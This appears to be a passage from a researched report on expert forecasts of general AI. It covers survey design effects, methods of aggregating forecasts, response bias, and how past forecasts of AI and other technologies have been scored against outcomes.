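Respondents may also have taken FAOL to mean that machines have actually replaced workers, although the survey told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. Even careful readers make this mistake. Sarma and colleagues, for example, write in their review that the FAOL estimate requires "economic deployment" as well as capability. Respondents had less time to get it right. AI Impacts estimated that the median person spent 16 minutes on the whole survey.

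Researchers with a settled view of when machines will match people at everything would not move their date by more than half a century because a question asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks". Many of those surveyed probably form an opinion as they answer. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree.

AI Impacts gets a date in a third way, by asking people how far their own area of AI has come toward human level since they started working in it. If someone has worked in an area for five years and thinks it has covered 20 percent of the distance, the remaining 80 percent would take 20 more years at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years that the direct questions gave for HLMI than to the 93 they gave for FAOL. However, the projection covers only the respondent's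 own area.

The choice of question affects how we judge the White House report. In the 2016 survey, the 10 percent date for FAOL was 2036, 20 years ahead. Anyone relying on that answer could reasonably have called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, as the covering letter did. The 10 percent date for HLMI was 2025, and drawing a straight line from there to its 50 percent date gives a chance of about 22 percent by 2036. The results came out in 2017, too late for the council to use either answer.

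Articles that give a date from the surveys usually give only the earlier one. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. He thinks publishing two separate results makes it easier for readers to choose the one that fits what they already believe.

### Naming years or naming probabilities

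AI Impacts also randomly assigns respondents to one of two question formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, people give the number of years until HLMI is 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a definite forecast could answer either version from the same curve of probability over time.

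In 2023, people who named years put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. The individual answers, which Adamczewski tabulates, differ in the same direction. The median respondent who named years thought HLMI was 50 percent likely within 20 years. Among those who named probabilities, the median answer was only 30 percent for 20 years and reached 50 percent at 40 years.

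The forecasts for retail salespeople show how much the form of the question can change what looks like a typical opinion. Among people who named probabilities, the median respondent gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do the job by 2043. Among people who named years, about 85 percent gave 2043 or an earlier year.

Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question produces better forecasts, so they give both equal weight. Using only one would have made the 2023 headline date about 2040 or about 2057. The first is less than twenty years after the survey and the second is more than thirty, so this choice alone could decide whether researchers seemed to expect HLMI to be "decades" away.

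Comparisons between surveys are more reliable than the dates themselves. People who named probabilities gave later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the effect should largely cancel out between years. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The FAOL date also moved much closer between those two surveys. The trend from 2016 to 2022 is less clear, because the FAOL date moved 26 years later while the HLMI date hardly changed.

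### From three answers to one date

Grace and colleagues first discard any set of three answers that is incomplete or impossible, such as one in which the chance that HLMI has arrived falls over time. In 2023, about 200 of some 2,750 respondents gave at least one impossible set.

The next step is to fit a gamma curve to each remaining set. A gamma curve starts at zero, rises and levels off toward 100 percent, and two numbers set its shape and scale. It fits many forecasts well. For example, among people who named years for HLMI, the median answers were a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50. A gamma curve that passes through 50 percent at 20 years can come close to the other two answers, reaching 10 percent just before year 5 and 90 percent at about year 53.

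With only two numbers to adjust, however, the curve can't match every set of three answers. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI will either come soon or take a very long time. She answers 10 percent within 5 years, 50 percent within 10 and 90 percent within 100. A gamma curve through her first two points reaches 90 percent after about 18 years, so it doesn't reflect her view that HLMI could take much longer.

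Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each respondent's answers by minimizing the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. When no curve fits all three points, this method tends to match two and miss the third. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15 percent of the answers he examined. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent, which reduced the chance of a later arrival from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 5,000.

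These errors have surprisingly little effect on the combined forecast. It barely changed when Adamczewski tried a different measure of fit, several other standard curves, and curves of his own that always pass through all three points. His own curves are part of a paid product, so he had some incentive to find that they made a bigger difference.

How the curves are combined matters more. Averaging the years doesn't work, because some people answer "never", which AI Impacts records as 100 million years. The average answer for when FAOL would be 50 percent likely was about 784,000 years, and one "never" in every 130 answers is enough to produce a figure that large. Grace and colleagues therefore average the probabilities for each year.

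The way forecasts are combined can change the date considerably. In a small example, Ana's probability that general AI has arrived rises evenly from zero to 100 percent over 20 years, and Ben's does the same over 200 years. Their 50 percent dates are 10 and 100 years away, which average to 55 years. If we average their probabilities instead, we reach 50 percent after only about 18 years, when Ana is at 91 percent and Ben is at 9.

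With two people there is no middle person, so we add Carla, who agrees with Ben. The median person's date is now 100 years away. The average probability reaches 50 percent after 50 years, when Ana is at 100 percent and the other two are at 25. Ana's early, confident forecast makes the averaged date half as far away as the median, even though the other two disagree with her.

Adamczewski compared the published method with one that uses the median and combines the answers about tasks and occupations, giving each question equal weight:

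| What had to arrive | How he combined people's curves | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Either, with equal weight | Median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50 percent date for FAOL is 2110 in his table and 2116 in the published paper. His date of 2073 is 26 years later than the published date for HLMI, but most of that difference comes from combining the two questions. When he kept them separate, his method gave nearly the same 50 percent dates as the published one. The combined date is a compromise between two conflicting sets of answers, and we have no particular reason to think it is closer to the truth than either.

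The method of combining forecasts has more effect on the early and late dates. The median gives a lower chance of early arrival than the mean and a higher chance of arrival by a late date, because the mean gives more weight to small groups with extreme views. The mean can't reach 80 percent while more than a fifth of respondents remain close to zero, which helps explain why the FAOL date in the table is as late as 2843.

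Part of the probability that the surveys give to early dates comes from a minority who expect general AI soon, which matters for anyone who uses the surveys to argue that it might come soon. But the median respondent also gave HLMI a 10 percent chance within 5 years when asked to name a year, and within 10 years when asked to name a probability. So a chance of about one in ten by the early 2030s was an ordinary opinion in 2023.

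People were also sharply divided about FAOL, which the combined forecast doesn't show. When Adamczewski plotted their probabilities that FAOL would arrive by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large group near zero and another near 100 percent.

Some statisticians prefer to combine forecasts with the geometric mean of the odds, which responds more strongly to extreme probabilities. If two people give 1 and 10 percent, this method gives about 3.2 percent, while the ordinary average is 5.5. If the first person changes her answer to 0.1 percent, the geometric method's result falls to 1.0 percent and the average to about 5. Adamczewski couldn't apply the method directly to the survey because many of the curves are practically at 0 or 100 percent, and one such curve can force the combined result to the same extreme.

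He calls the median "merely" convenient and has very low confidence that it improves on the mean. He is much more confident that a survey should report the range of individual opinion as well as the combined forecast. The middle half of his respondents gave probabilities between 1 and 60 percent that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048.

### Who replies

Of the people AI Impacts invited to its surveys, 17 percent responded in 2022, 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. A larger survey with the same response rate wouldn't correct for any difference between those who answer and those who don't. If the 85 percent who didn't answer in 2023 expected HLMI ten years later, on average, than those who did, the average for everyone invited would be eight and a half years later than the average among respondents, whether 300 people responded or 3,000.

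Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply, though citation counts made no significant difference to HLMI forecasts.

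Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia replied at 84 percent of the overall rate and expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others. They made up about 39 percent of the people who answered the HLMI question and gave their region. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise that share to about 46 percent and move the average date earlier by less than a year.

These checks can detect differences in background, but not whether people who expect HLMI soon were more eager to take part than colleagues with similar careers. The best evidence against a large effect of that kind is that only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. But this also means that most of the forecasts come from people who haven't studied the question closely, which may help explain why the wording affects their answers so much.

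A higher response rate would not fully fix the shortage of researchers from the leading AI companies, because those who don't publish at the six venues never receive an invitation.

Adding the missing company researchers might not change the average much. Suppose they should make up 10 percent of the sample but make up only 5, and that they expect HLMI ten years earlier than everyone else. Correcting this would make the average about six months earlier. Their absence matters more if they know something that outsiders don't, but even if they all replied, an average that counts every answer equally would reflect little of that knowledge.

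### Grace's replies to critics

Some critics thought that many survey respondents had skipped questions, because only part of the sample answered each one. Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that each question was shown to a random part of the sample, and that on average 96 percent of those who see an ordinary question answer it. Another objection is that people might leave when they dislike the questions. She replies that 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. That reply is weaker for 2022, when only 73 percent finished.

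Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but thinks there are too few of them to have much effect. To check, she looked only at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the risk figure, but she reports no such check for the HLMI date, so the evidence doesn't extend to it.

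She also defends the response rate. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26 percent, but suggested that about 10 percent should be expected for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. By that standard, 15 percent was good and the 10 percent in 2024 was normal. But a normal response rate doesn't rule out a biased sample, because other surveys may be biased too.

Grace compares her 2023 AI Impacts survey with one by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), which was 53 percent larger but had a response rate of 4 percent. By her account, O'Donovan and colleagues didn't clearly explain how they chose whom to invite, reported no effort to measure bias from people who didn't reply, and excluded 20 percent of the completed surveys. If she is right, the smaller survey is at least as good a guide to what AI researchers think.

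But Grace runs a competing survey, and the comparison is less favorable to her latest one. The response rate was closer to 4 percent in 2024 than in 2023. AI Impacts also excluded 23 percent of its replies that year because they came from people it had invited by mistake. That is a sound reason, and we can't judge much from the number of exclusions without knowing the reason for them.

The form of the question may also matter. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, probably the same one, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 51 percent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control at 10 percent or more. Both results can be accurate because a person may consider a disaster possible and still worry more about something else.

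Some critics object that experts shouldn't guess at such uncertain events without a well-supported model. Grace replies that policy always depends on guesses about the future, even if they are unstated. A government that decides to wait is also relying on a guess about when general AI will arrive. This is a good reason to ask researchers for their forecasts, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

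### Predicting what other experts will say

Some questions put to LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, raise a different problem of wording because they ask panelists to predict what share of the panel will hold a given opinion in the future. The institute can settle these predictions by asking the panel again, which is useful when no measurement could settle the question.

One question described a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert predicted that by 2030, 23 percent of panelists would say that this scenario came closest to the actual state of AI. The institute first reported the answer as though experts had given rapid progress a 23 percent chance. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including one who writes as titotal, pointed out that this was a different claim. The institute then corrected its report and a forum post, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal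 Expert AI Panel*, to match the original question.

The share of a panel expected to believe that an event has happened can be very different from the probability of the event. A panelist who is certain that rapid progress won't happen would still answer "23 percent" if she expects 23 percent of her colleagues to believe that it has. Another panelist might give the same answer because she sees a 23 percent chance of progress so obvious that everyone would agree it had happened, and expects that otherwise nobody would think so.

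LEAP's 2026 question about general AI partly avoids this confusion, because a majority of the panel either will or won't agree that general AI exists, so a probability makes sense as an answer. But the 2050 date is still a forecast of when experts will be convinced.

To answer well, panelists also need to know how their colleagues think. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. Only 10 percent said "a lot" and 44 percent said "not much", although their forecasts differed widely. Many of them may have overestimated how closely their colleagues agreed with them. If LEAP's panelists make the same mistake, their predictions about the panel will contain errors unrelated to AI.

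## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

We can't yet score most forecasts of general AI, but we can score forecasts of test results, sales and particular tasks. Since 2021, AI researchers and professional forecasters have mostly expected AI to do worse on tests than it did. People who predicted that machines would soon replace human workers have mostly been too early. Both patterns have exceptions, and we can't learn much from either about the accuracy of a forecast for a date decades away.

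### Machines that were supposed to replace people

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2026, 61 years later, they still can't.

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, software reads some kinds of scan well, but his advice was wrong, since hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones.

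Promises of self-driving cars failed in a similar way. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Another company, Waymo, did open a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but people still drive nearly all cars today.

Musk also predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false, though AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Another forecaster listed there gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but in 2026 OpenAI reported that a later model had solved one, so he may have been wrong by only a year.

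These examples can't show how often such predictions fail, because only those with early dates can have failed by now. The same is true of the old predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied. Researchers surveyed in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* expected AI to write a bestselling book by 2049 and work as a surgeon by 2053, and those dates could still prove much too late.

### Test scores since 2021

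Questions about a fixed date avoid this problem, because the forecast can turn out too high or too low. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four tests for each of the next four Junes. One test, MATH, consists of competition mathematics problems, and the best model at the time scored 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reported that the actual score was 50.3 percent, about what they had expected for 2025.

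The forecasters also expected AI to score 57 percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and it scored about 68. Both results fell outside the range they had considered 90 percent likely. Progress was somewhat faster than they predicted in understanding video, and somewhat slower on the fourth test, which uses images altered to fool the model.

The size of the MATH error depended on a single day. Researchers published the 50.3 percent result on the forecasts' target date. A day earlier, the best score was still about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have looked too optimistic.

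The contest software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of superforecasters, to predict the 2026 MATH score using software without that limit. The 2022 result was already higher than about three quarters of the range they gave for 2026.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the second year, and they were much more accurate. In June 2023 the best scores were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. The Metaculus crowd was slightly more accurate than he was, while the contest's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

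*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI's dangers, reports that experts underestimated progress in that second round even more than forecasters did. Steinhardt got that impression from informal conversations in 2022, but in 2023 he found the reverse. He suspected that experts do better when they have to write down a number and can earn a little money for being right.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the results AI went on to achieve:

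| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Score on MMLU | 25 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5 percent | 20.1 percent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 percent | 2.3 percent |

The same improvements in language models raised all four scores in the table, so the results are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the experts' figures would have given all four together a chance of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 32,000.

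Both groups were too optimistic about green technology in the same tournament, so neither habitually underestimates technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million.

Experts' forecasts were still too low in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel forecast AI scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, several years earlier than forecast, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But the difference between 14 and 33 percent is only about three problems. A reader pointed out that the set contained 15, so the scores correspond to about two and five correct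 answers.

The median LEAP expert forecast that METR's 80 percent time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, which is probably also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was already 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey closed. That is a little less than the four hours Naam read from METR's chart.

GPT-6 Astra has a reported time horizon of 40 hours at 50 percent success, up to 2.5 times Mythos Preview's. If the horizon at 80 percent success grew by the same factor, it would now be nearly eight hours, which the median expert didn't expect until 2030.

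### Dates for particular tasks

The AI Impacts surveys allow a longer test, because researchers have been dating specific tasks in them since 2016. Five of those dates can be compared with events:

| Task | Survey | 50 percent date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate languages | 2016 | 2024 | Hard to date, because people set the bar differently |
| Write a high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Done by 2023 |
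| Drive a truck | 2016 | 2027 | People still drive nearly all trucks |
| Write simple Python code | 2022 | About 2027 | Done by 2024 at the latest |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Apparently done in 2026 |

The evidence for the essay is OpenAI's March 2023 report that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on an advanced high-school exam in US history, which includes essays. For mathematics, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) counts more than a dozen open questions that AI agents had recently settled with software-checked proofs. People can dispute whether those problems were important enough to qualify, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would settle the matter if it is correct.

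AI Impacts counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to. The three tasks AI has done therefore became feasible even earlier than the table suggests.

Five tasks picked with hindsight are weak evidence, but Levermore (2023) checked all 32 tasks from the first survey in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. By his estimate, the researchers had expected about 9 to be feasible within five and a half years, and 10 were. Progress was faster than they expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics.

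Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. After a correction to his judgments on two tasks, Levermore gives the researchers a score of 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long. Both scores are worse, so the researchers were about right on the overall pace.

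They were less successful at predicting which tasks would come first. They knew something about the order, since their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks. But someone who gave every task the same 28 percent chance (the researchers' average of 9 in 32) would have scored about 0.22, almost as well as they did. Levermore's method rounded many of their probabilities down, so they may deserve a slightly better score.

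The form of the question also affects how accurate a forecast appears. Researchers asked to name a year gave AI an even chance of writing a top-forty hit by 2026. Those asked for a probability gave a median of 27.5 percent for the same year. If AI wrote such a hit this year, the first group's forecast would look about right and the second group's too low.

Scoring the forecasts again could now test many more of them. The researchers expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be feasible within ten years, and that period ended in mid-2026.

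### Grading the early forecasts

AI progress has so far been slower than the AI Futures Project predicted in its scenario, *AI 2027*. The group's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Its annualized revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

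The overall figure depends on how the group averages the predictions. Averaging within each category first gives 58 to 66 percent, but the mean of all 15 predictions is 75 percent and the median is 84. The group prefers the lower range because 7 of the predictions concern computing power, which would otherwise dominate the result.

The estimate also depends on which predictions the group counts. By the time the AI Futures Project raised it to 70 to 90 percent in August 2026, the group had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where the result was disappointing. Some of the apparent catching up may come from that change. The scenario's largest numerical error concerned public attention to AI, which had barely grown on the survey measure the group chose. The scenario also predicted that China would combine its AI projects by mid-2026, which had not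 happened.

The main events of *AI 2027* take place in 2027, so nobody can grade them yet. Its timing was also never a joint forecast. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that it was close to Kokotajlo's median date when they began writing. Lifland's own median for AI that codes better than any human was 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate than their model's late 2028.

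Kokotajlo has expected some changes too late and others too soon. In a 2021 blog post about the following five years, he predicted that the US would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda, which didn't arrive. *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, praises the post as almost entirely right, but that blog's writer helped write *AI 2027*.

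Another well-known early forecast, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted general AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of the essay's eight major predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fall away.

### A year that forecasters got nearly right

The best results on tests come from a survey that the website AI Digest ran about progress during 2025. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

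| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
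| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4 percent | 2 percent | 0.6 percent |

Two of the five forecasts of test scores were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some were less impressive than the starting values suggest, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. That raised the best FrontierMath score to 24 percent and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7 percent. About two thirds of the participants answered after the announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

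The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave an old figure for OpenAI. The correct starting total was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, and actual revenue grew about 4.8-fold. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that revenue kept growing quickly in 2026, and that by August OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion, about three times its level a year earlier.

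Participants also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high" in 2025, which it did. They had doubted that models could give much help to people without expert training.

### Late on tests, early on jobs?

The records suggest that experts usually expect success on tests too late and the replacement of workers too early, but there are important exceptions. Progress on altered images was slower than Steinhardt's forecasters expected, and both *AI 2027* and the 2025 survey were too optimistic about SWE-bench. Forecasters also greatly underestimated revenue, which measures what customers will pay for rather than how models do on tests.

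The difference may be how much of a job AI has to do. Developers can train models for a test, and a computer can grade the answers. Customers will pay for a tool that does half of someone's work, so revenue can grow quickly while the same people keep their jobs. To replace a radiologist or a driver, AI has to do the whole job, reliably enough that hospitals, passengers and insurers accept it. This explanation fits the examples, but we came up with it after the outcomes were known.

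*Hurtling through 2026* offers a better test because one person made both kinds of forecast. In January 2026, the writer chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI an 80 percent chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20 percent chance of doing each harder one. The writer scored the forecasts in August with help from two AI models.

Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and one model had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. No AI had organized a wedding for 100 guests, one of the harder tasks, and nobody had shown one organizing a child's birthday party, one of the easier ones. Planned Obsolescence judged mathematics to be well ahead of the forecasts and logistics roughly on schedule. Overall, AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than the writer had predicted.

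AI has progressed further in mathematics than in ordinary errands, but a forecaster who expects this gap can avoid predicting success at errands too early. The writer also warns that easily specified tasks are often easier for AI, so even this mixed list may make progress look faster than it is.

Almost all the forecasts that predicted progress too late date from 2021 to 2025, when AI improved very quickly. Anyone who expected rapid progress would have done well in that period, whether or not they had good reasons. Respondents to the earlier 2016 survey were about right on average, so we can't assume that experts will keep predicting progress too late.

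### From one year to thirty

Even one-year forecasts often fail. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions, made from 2018 to 2025, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48 percent hit rate could come from bold predictions or from poor ones, because it doesn't account for how likely each event seemed.

In the XPT, forecasters' accuracy on questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their forecasts of long-term risks. Short-term skill could still help with long-term forecasting, but the most accurate forecasters disagreed with one another about the long term, so we can't find the right answer by asking them.

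Participants in the 2025 survey were about right in their forecasts of AI test results, and their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2030. The AI Futures Project pointed out that this "would naively indicate" that AI is on track for that date. But participants who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the test results about equally well, so the same reasoning would also support their later dates.

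Epoch AI explains that two people can expect the same test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland expects general AI fairly soon, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away. They differ largely over how well benchmarks measure progress toward general AI, so a forecast of next year's scores can't settle their disagreement.

Forecasting a few years ahead may not take much skill beyond noticing the trend. Individual XPT participants did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the formula that extended the trend.

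A forecast that looks accurate after one year can be badly wrong after ten. If time horizons double every four months and a forecaster expects them to double every seven, her estimate will be too low by a factor of about 2.4 after one year. METR's estimates for a single model can be more uncertain than that, so one year of results might not reveal her mistake. After ten years, her estimate would be too low by a factor of about 7,400.

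Short-term results can undermine a long-range forecast more than they can confirm it. In 2023, researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics three years after it reached high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If AI has now solved one, they badly misjudged how hard that task was compared with the other tasks, and their date for HLMI deserves less weight. We still don't know when AI will manage the rest.

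The next large group of XPT questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists. The experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent. Those forecasts will be eight years old in 2030, while the 2016 survey's 45-year forecast for HLMI runs until 2061.

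## How long-range forecasts of other technologies turned out

Researchers have checked some of the predictions people made about other technologies ten, twenty or thirty years ahead. The success rates they report range from 14 to 76 percent, and much of the difference comes from what each study counted as a success. Several of the studies found that forecasters did better on computers and communications than on most other subjects.

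### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, compared the list with what had happened. According to Luke Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale from remarkable to absurd, and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was in the top two grades. About 45 percent of the forecasts met that standard.

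The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. Human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining were among the lowest rated. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field.

Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing had been getting cheaper and more capable for years, so forecasters had a trend to follow. But following a trend didn't always help. The economist John Kay (1998) points out in *The future is not what it used to be* that projecting the historical pace of change from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and drugs, and underestimated it only in electronics.

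Kahn and Wiener seem to have been much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. They described a second list of "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means a chance of between 17 and 83 percent. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each innovation on the main list a chance above 83 percent. If so, at least 83 of the 100 should have arrived. He acknowledges that their intentions are hard to determine, since they also wrote that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

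### Why one study finds 14 percent and another 76

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. About 38 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer-range ones.

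*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) reported a much more favorable result. Kott and Perconti collected 81 statements about land warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), each judging only those within their own expertise. The average rating was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65.

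The two studies used very different rules for judging whether a forecast had succeeded. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30 percent of the time horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed if the event happened between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti required only that some country had tested a working system, put it on sale or begun using it by 2020.

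Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success. Under the 30 percent rule it would be a failure, because the weapon appeared 15 years early and 30 percent of 25 years is only seven and a half. Fye and colleagues also left out forecasts of more than 20 years, so their 14 percent figure doesn't describe the range that Kott and Perconti studied.

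The stricter rule is closer to what people want from a date for general AI, though neither rule is wrong. Even the stricter rule is generous over long periods. Under it, the 2016 AI Impacts survey's forecast of 2061 would count as correct if high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrived at any time from about 2048 to 2074.

Kott and Perconti worked for the Army Research Laboratory, which had reason to hope that long-range forecasts were useful. They also scored the forecasts in 2018, two years early. A more serious weakness, which they acknowledge, is that they didn't count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. If general AI arrives before 2036, the White House will have made this kind of mistake, and the 0.76 figure doesn't measure how common such mistakes are.

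The other evidence on forecasts this far ahead is thin. Kott and Perconti cite a 1981 exercise on mental health care, in which forecasters said that nine developments would happen by 2011 and nine would not. They were right about 13 of the 18. Someone flipping a coin for each would do at least that well about one time in 20, so the result is only weak evidence of skill.

Fye and colleagues found that events were as likely to come earlier than predicted as later, contrary to the common assumption that mistaken forecasts of technology are mostly too optimistic. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) studied predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise made little difference, and predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predicting that something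 won't happen for decades is therefore not especially safe.

### Experts and trend lines

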